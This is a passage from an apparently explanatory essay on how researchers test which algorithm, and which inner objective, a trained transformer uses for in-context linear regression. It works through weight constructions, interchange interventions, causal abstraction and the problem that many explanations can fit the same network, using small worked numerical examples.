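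They are weaker evidence that it runs Newton's method. Fu and colleagues prove that a transformer can perform one Newton iteration per layer, after a fixed number of extra layers. *How Well Can Transformers Emulate In-context Newton's Method?* (Giannou, Yang and colleagues, 2024) shows that linear attention alone can perform one iteration in two layers. Neither construction performs three iterations per layer. And because each layer has its own readout, the readout may extract an estimate that later layers don't use.

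Newton's estimates also have a gradient description. If M starts at the step size, 1/10, the running example without a penalty gives the following slopes on the way to 7/5:

| Newton iterations | M | Slope, 7M | Plain gradient steps that give the same slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1 | 0.7 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.15 | 1.05 | 2 |
| 2 | 0.1875 | 1.3125 | 4 |
| 3 | 0.1992 | 1.3945 | 8 |

Gradient descent also reaches every Newton estimate here, and each Newton iteration doubles the number of gradient steps needed to reach it. Fu and colleagues start from a multiple of S, so their estimates don't match those of gradient descent exactly. But for any starting matrix, each Newton iteration changes the estimate v by M(Xᵀy − Sv), which is a gradient step on half the squared error with preconditioner M.

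In a note added after the first version of their paper, Fu and colleagues report that Vladymyrov and colleagues (2024) later found a variant of gradient descent that mimics the Newton method by implicitly approximating the inverse. Fu and colleagues reasonably count this as support for their claim about the rate of convergence, but it also means that we can't use the rate to distinguish a Newton method from a sufficiently elaborate gradient method.

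The choice between these descriptions matters for the inner objective. The update of M uses only the inputs, and the labels enter in one final multiplication, so a network that worked this way would never compute how well its current slope fits the labels. Another network that computed M(Xᵀy − Sv) at each step would use the gradient of the squared error and still give the same estimate at every layer.

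### Comparing trained weights with constructed ones

Another approach is to write down weights that carry out an algorithm and check whether training finds them. Hagiwara (2026), in *In-context learning of closed form solution to simple linear regression task*, did this for fitting a line with an intercept. The least-squares prediction at a new input u is

ȳ + (C/V)(u − x̄),

where x̄ and ȳ are the averages of the inputs and labels, V is the variance of the inputs and C is their covariance with the labels. For inputs 1 and 2 and labels 1 and 3, V = 1/4 and C = 1/2, so the slope is 2 and the line passes through both points.

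Attention can multiply and add, but this formula also requires division. Hagiwara's construction uses layer normalisation to divide, since layer normalisation subtracts the average of the entries at each position and divides by their standard deviation. The construction's second layer produces four entries, V, δ, −δ and −V, where δ is a tiny multiple of C(u − x̄). Their average is 0 and their standard deviation is almost exactly V/√2, so normalising turns δ into √2δ/V, which is the formula's slope term up to a known factor. The construction does not compute prediction errors or a loss.

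Hagiwara then trained ten two-layer networks of this shape on contexts of 50 examples, with the least-squares prediction as the target. If a network divides as the construction does, the reciprocal of the standard deviation in its second layer should correlate positively with 1/V. The correlation exceeded 0.9 in only two runs. It was 0.51 in the most accurate run and 0.10 in another fairly accurate one. Even in the run Hagiwara analysed in detail, where the correlation was 0.91, the constructed mechanism didn't account for the whole output. Hagiwara concludes that this network had a further mechanism that improved the fit, and that other runs may have used different solvers.

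A follow-up, *In-context learning of solution to simple linear regression task* (2026), added a mask that keeps the new input out of the averages. Again, two of ten runs had a correlation above 0.9. In the run that Hagiwara analysed, the output matched the least-squares formula almost perfectly, but the network split the computation differently from the construction. The activations at the new input supplied the slope, and those at the 50 examples corrected the constant. Both parts also contained terms that the formula lacks, such as ȳ/V, whose coefficients of about 0.72 and −0.72 cancelled out.

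According to Hagiwara, these differences arise because different attention weights can do the same calculation. For instance, a layer that receives a and a + b can give the same output as one that receives a and b, if its weights subtract a from a + b. This ambiguity is real, but allowing for it makes the comparison less demanding, since more constructions will then match a given network.

Accuracy didn't distinguish the closed form from gradient descent either. Four gradient steps with the best step size had a mean squared error of 0.000061, compared with 0.000058 for the trained network. Hagiwara's construction for two gradient steps needs three layers and the network had only two, which is a stronger argument against gradient descent. Hagiwara acknowledges that a larger network might use gradient descent.

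Weights can also suggest where in a network a decision forms. In *Implicit Statistical Inference in Transformers*, Chaudhry and Gadkari (2026) trained two-layer transformers to tell which of two Gaussian distributions a point came from, given labelled examples. When the distributions differed in their means, the weights of some first-layer attention heads aligned closely with the direction of the final decision. When they differed only in variance, strong alignment appeared only in the second layer. Chaudhry and Gadkari suggest that the heads contribute to the decision independently in the first case and compute in sequence in the second, but describe this evidence as correlational.

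They looked for the log-likelihood ratio, the logarithm of how many times more probable the point is under one distribution than under the other. They point out that training determines the internal decision statistic only up to a scale and an added constant. The constant could represent unequal prior odds or unequal losses for the two errors, so priors and losses are interchangeable inside the network too.

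### Swapping quantities between runs

In an intervention, researchers change some activations during the forward pass and measure the effect on the output. Gibson and colleagues, for example, traced the circuits in their Markov-chain transformers by replacing the signal between two components with its average over many sequences. If the output barely changed, that connection was unnecessary.

Networks that generalised to new chains contained a circuit called an induction head. Its first layer records which symbol came before each position. Its second layer uses this record to find earlier occurrences of the current symbol and read what followed them. In networks that had memorised the training chains, the second layer instead pooled information from the whole sequence to identify the chain. Attention patterns therefore distinguished the two kinds of network without reference to their predictions.

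A more specific test copies a quantity from one run into another. Suppose the candidate algorithm computes Xᵀy and XᵀX + λ, then divides the first by the second. In the running context, which serves as the base, these values are 7 and 6. In a source context with the same labels but inputs 1 and 1, they are 4 and 3. If the experimenter copies the activations that supposedly hold Xᵀy from the source run into the base run, the slope should change from 7/6 to 4/6.

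The kernel formula gives the same prediction as the other algorithm in every ordinary run, so no context can distinguish the two, but a swap can because they respond to it differently. The kernel formula's intermediate quantities are the coefficients of the examples, which are (−1/6, 2/3) in the base run and (−1/3, 5/3) in the source run. Copying the source coefficients into the base run gives a prediction of −1/3 + 2 × 5/3 = 3 at x′ = 1.

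When a network matches an algorithm under such swaps, researchers call the relation causal abstraction. In the strict form that *Parasite Features* (2026) describes, the network and the algorithm must give the same output for every pair of base and source inputs. In practice, researchers sample pairs and report the share on which the outputs agree, called the interchange-intervention accuracy. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) illustrates why the test is useful with a small trained network whose weights don't reveal whether it implements a given algorithm.

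*Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023) emphasises that a network implements an algorithm only relative to an alignment, which assigns a set of activations to each of the algorithm's variables and specifies how to translate between the two. The result of an experiment therefore depends on which activations the experimenter examines.

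### When several algorithms pass the test

Méloux and colleagues exhaustively searched small networks, including one with two hidden layers of three neurons each that computed XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. XOR has many formulas. Two of them, "A or B, but not both" and "A without B, or B without A", need different intermediate results.

The researchers first found 85 subnetworks that could compute XOR on their own without errors. They listed every consistent way to read each subnetwork's neurons as logic gates, and found an average of about 536. They then started instead from two candidate algorithms and searched for neurons that matched the algorithms' intermediate gates when values were swapped. Both algorithms achieved perfect accuracy, with 159 alignments in total.

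Other networks also had multiple explanations. When Méloux and colleagues widened the hidden layers from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of perfect alignments from 8 to 3,700. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one perfect alignment. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number of explanations, but the effect levelled off after about four gates. They also trained a larger network to distinguish handwritten zeros from ones, and found 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers alone.

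Some of these explanations probably differ only slightly, for instance by one redundant neuron. XOR is also unusually permissive because its output is a single bit, which a wrong algorithm can easily get right after a swap. A regression network outputs a number, and a wrong algorithm would rarely predict exactly the right one, so one might expect far fewer algorithms to pass.

Whether that is true depends on which alignments the experimenter allows. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that, under fairly weak assumptions, any network can be perfectly aligned with any algorithm if the translation between activations and variables may be an arbitrary nonlinear function. They assume, among other things, that different inputs produce different activations and that the later layers can produce every possible output. Roughly, a flexible enough translation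 can then compute any variable from the activations and turn each swapped state into activations that give the required answer.

Experiments on language models with random weights confirmed this. The task was to complete sentences such as "Mary and John went out, and John gave a drink to" with the right name. Untrained models can't do the task, but nonlinear alignments still reached 100% interchange-intervention accuracy. Small trained models that couldn't solve the task also had perfect alignments.

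An unrestricted translation from the network's internal states to an algorithm's variables would find whatever variables the experimenter was looking for. Restricting the translation to linear functions avoids this problem, but it could miss the real variables if the network encodes them nonlinearly. The probes of Akyürek and colleagues suggest that a regression transformer encodes its variables nonlinearly.

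Sutter and colleagues also found that the alignment needed for perfect accuracy became simpler as training progressed. As a possible compromise, an experimenter could report the simplest alignment that suffices for the trained network and compare it with the simplest one that suffices for the same network before training. A large difference would suggest that training had produced the structure, but it wouldn't exclude a second algorithm with an equally simple alignment.

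Méloux and colleagues also question whether an explanation has to be unique. Someone who wants to predict or control a network can use any explanation that lets them do so reliably. They compare this to classical mechanics, where the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations make the same predictions from different underlying entities. This is enough for many purposes, but it doesn't settle whether the network has an inner objective, since one successful explanation may include a loss and another may not.

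### From an algorithm to an objective

Suppose that the evidence did single out one algorithm. The objective could still be open. Take an induction head that has seen the current symbol followed by B three times and by C once. Averaging what it finds gives B a probability of 3/4. That is also the value of q that minimises the log loss on these four cases,

−3 log q − log(1 − q),

although the circuit only counts and never computes a loss. If the network added one imaginary occurrence of each symbol, the probability would be 4/6. This is the posterior mean under a uniform prior on q, and also the minimiser of the log loss plus the penalty −log q − log(1 − q). Knowing that the network adds one to each count doesn't tell us which description is right.

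The same is true of gradient descent, even though it uses a gradient. If a network repeatedly adds 0.1 × (7 − 6v) to its slope v in the running example, it could be reducing a penalised error or finding the most probable slope, since the two objectives differ only by rescaling.

A network that reports its uncertainty as well as a prediction could provide more evidence. In the running example with σ² = τ² = 1, the slope and the predictive variance at x′ = 1 are both 7/6. Suppose an experimenter finds two internal quantities that seem to encode σ² and τ². Either raising σ² to 4 or lowering τ² to 1/4 makes λ equal to 4 and changes the slope to 7/9. But raising σ² should increase the variance to about 4.4, while lowering τ² should reduce it to about 1.1. If both predictions held across many contexts, the network would be representing the noise level and prior width separately, which it wouldn't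 need to do if it were only applying a penalty λ.

### What would favour a represented objective

Hubinger and colleagues reserve the term mesa-optimiser for systems that represent their objective explicitly. In an in-context learner, it is natural to look for the parts of the objective's gradient, which are the current estimate's errors on the examples and the strength of the penalty.

The gradient construction by Akyürek and colleagues stores the error wᵀx − y in its own entry, multiplies it by the input, and then subtracts a separate term for the penalty. Their Sherman–Morrison construction uses λ to set the initial inverse and never computes an error. Finding an error signal in a trained network would therefore be evidence for the gradient construction over the Sherman–Morrison one.

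An error signal is not sufficient, however, because one can rewrite the Sherman–Morrison updates to use errors. After the first example in the running context, the slope is 1/2. The error on the second example is 3 − 2 × 1/2 = 2, and adding a third of it to the slope gives 7/6. This method processes each example only once.

Overwriting the estimate can distinguish gradient descent from Sherman–Morrison updates. Gradient descent recalculates the errors on all the examples at every step, so it recovers from the change. With λ = 1 and a step size of 1/10, setting the slope to 2 makes the next estimates 1.5, 1.3 and 1.22, which converge to 7/6. Changing the slope from 1/2 to 1 between the two Sherman–Morrison updates, while leaving the stored inverse alone, makes the second update give 4/3 instead of 7/6, and nothing corrects it afterwards. Recovery at the predicted rate would be good evidence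 that the network keeps comparing its estimate with the whole context.

For the penalty, the best evidence would be a single internal quantity whose alteration shifts the solution correctly in many contexts. Suppose that changing it lowers the slope in the running example from 7/6 to 7/9, as raising λ from 1 to 4 would. The quantity might encode λ, or it might simply scale the output by 2/3. Other contexts can tell these apart:

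| Context | Slope before | Slope if λ rises to 4 | Slope if the output shrinks to 2/3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs 1 and 2, labels 1 and 3 | 7/6 | 7/9 | 7/9 |
| Input 1, label 1 | 1/2 | 1/5 | 1/3 |
| Input 3, label 3 | 9/10 | 9/13 | 3/5 |

Passing this test would show that the network has an adjustable penalty strength, but not that it computes a loss, because the closed-form solution responds to λ in the same way. Finding both a recalculated error signal and an adjustable λ would be more convincing. Even then, the penalty's contribution to each step, −λv, could be the error on an invented example whose label is 0.

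A network may have no such parts, even if it runs gradient descent. In the running example, the step v + 0.1 × (7 − 6v) is equal to 0.4v + 0.7. A network that computed the second form would produce the same sequence of estimates without representing an error. The penalty strength λ may be equally hard to find. If every training task had the same noise and prior variances, λ would be the same in every context, and swapping activations between contexts couldn't change it. In Akyürek and colleagues' gradient construction, λ is an entry in a weight matrix, so an experimenter would have to edit the weights. A network trained on contexts with different noise levels might estimate λ in its activations, but it would be a different network from the one being studied.

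Failing to find an error signal is weak evidence by itself that the network lacks one, since the network could encode the signal in a form that the search misses. To find out how much a failure means, researchers could run the same search on a network known to compute errors, such as one with hand-written weights for gradient descent. If the search succeeded there but failed in an ordinary transformer of similar size, the transformer would be more likely to lack a separate error signal. The ridge objective might then describe the transformer's predictions without corresponding to anything it computes.
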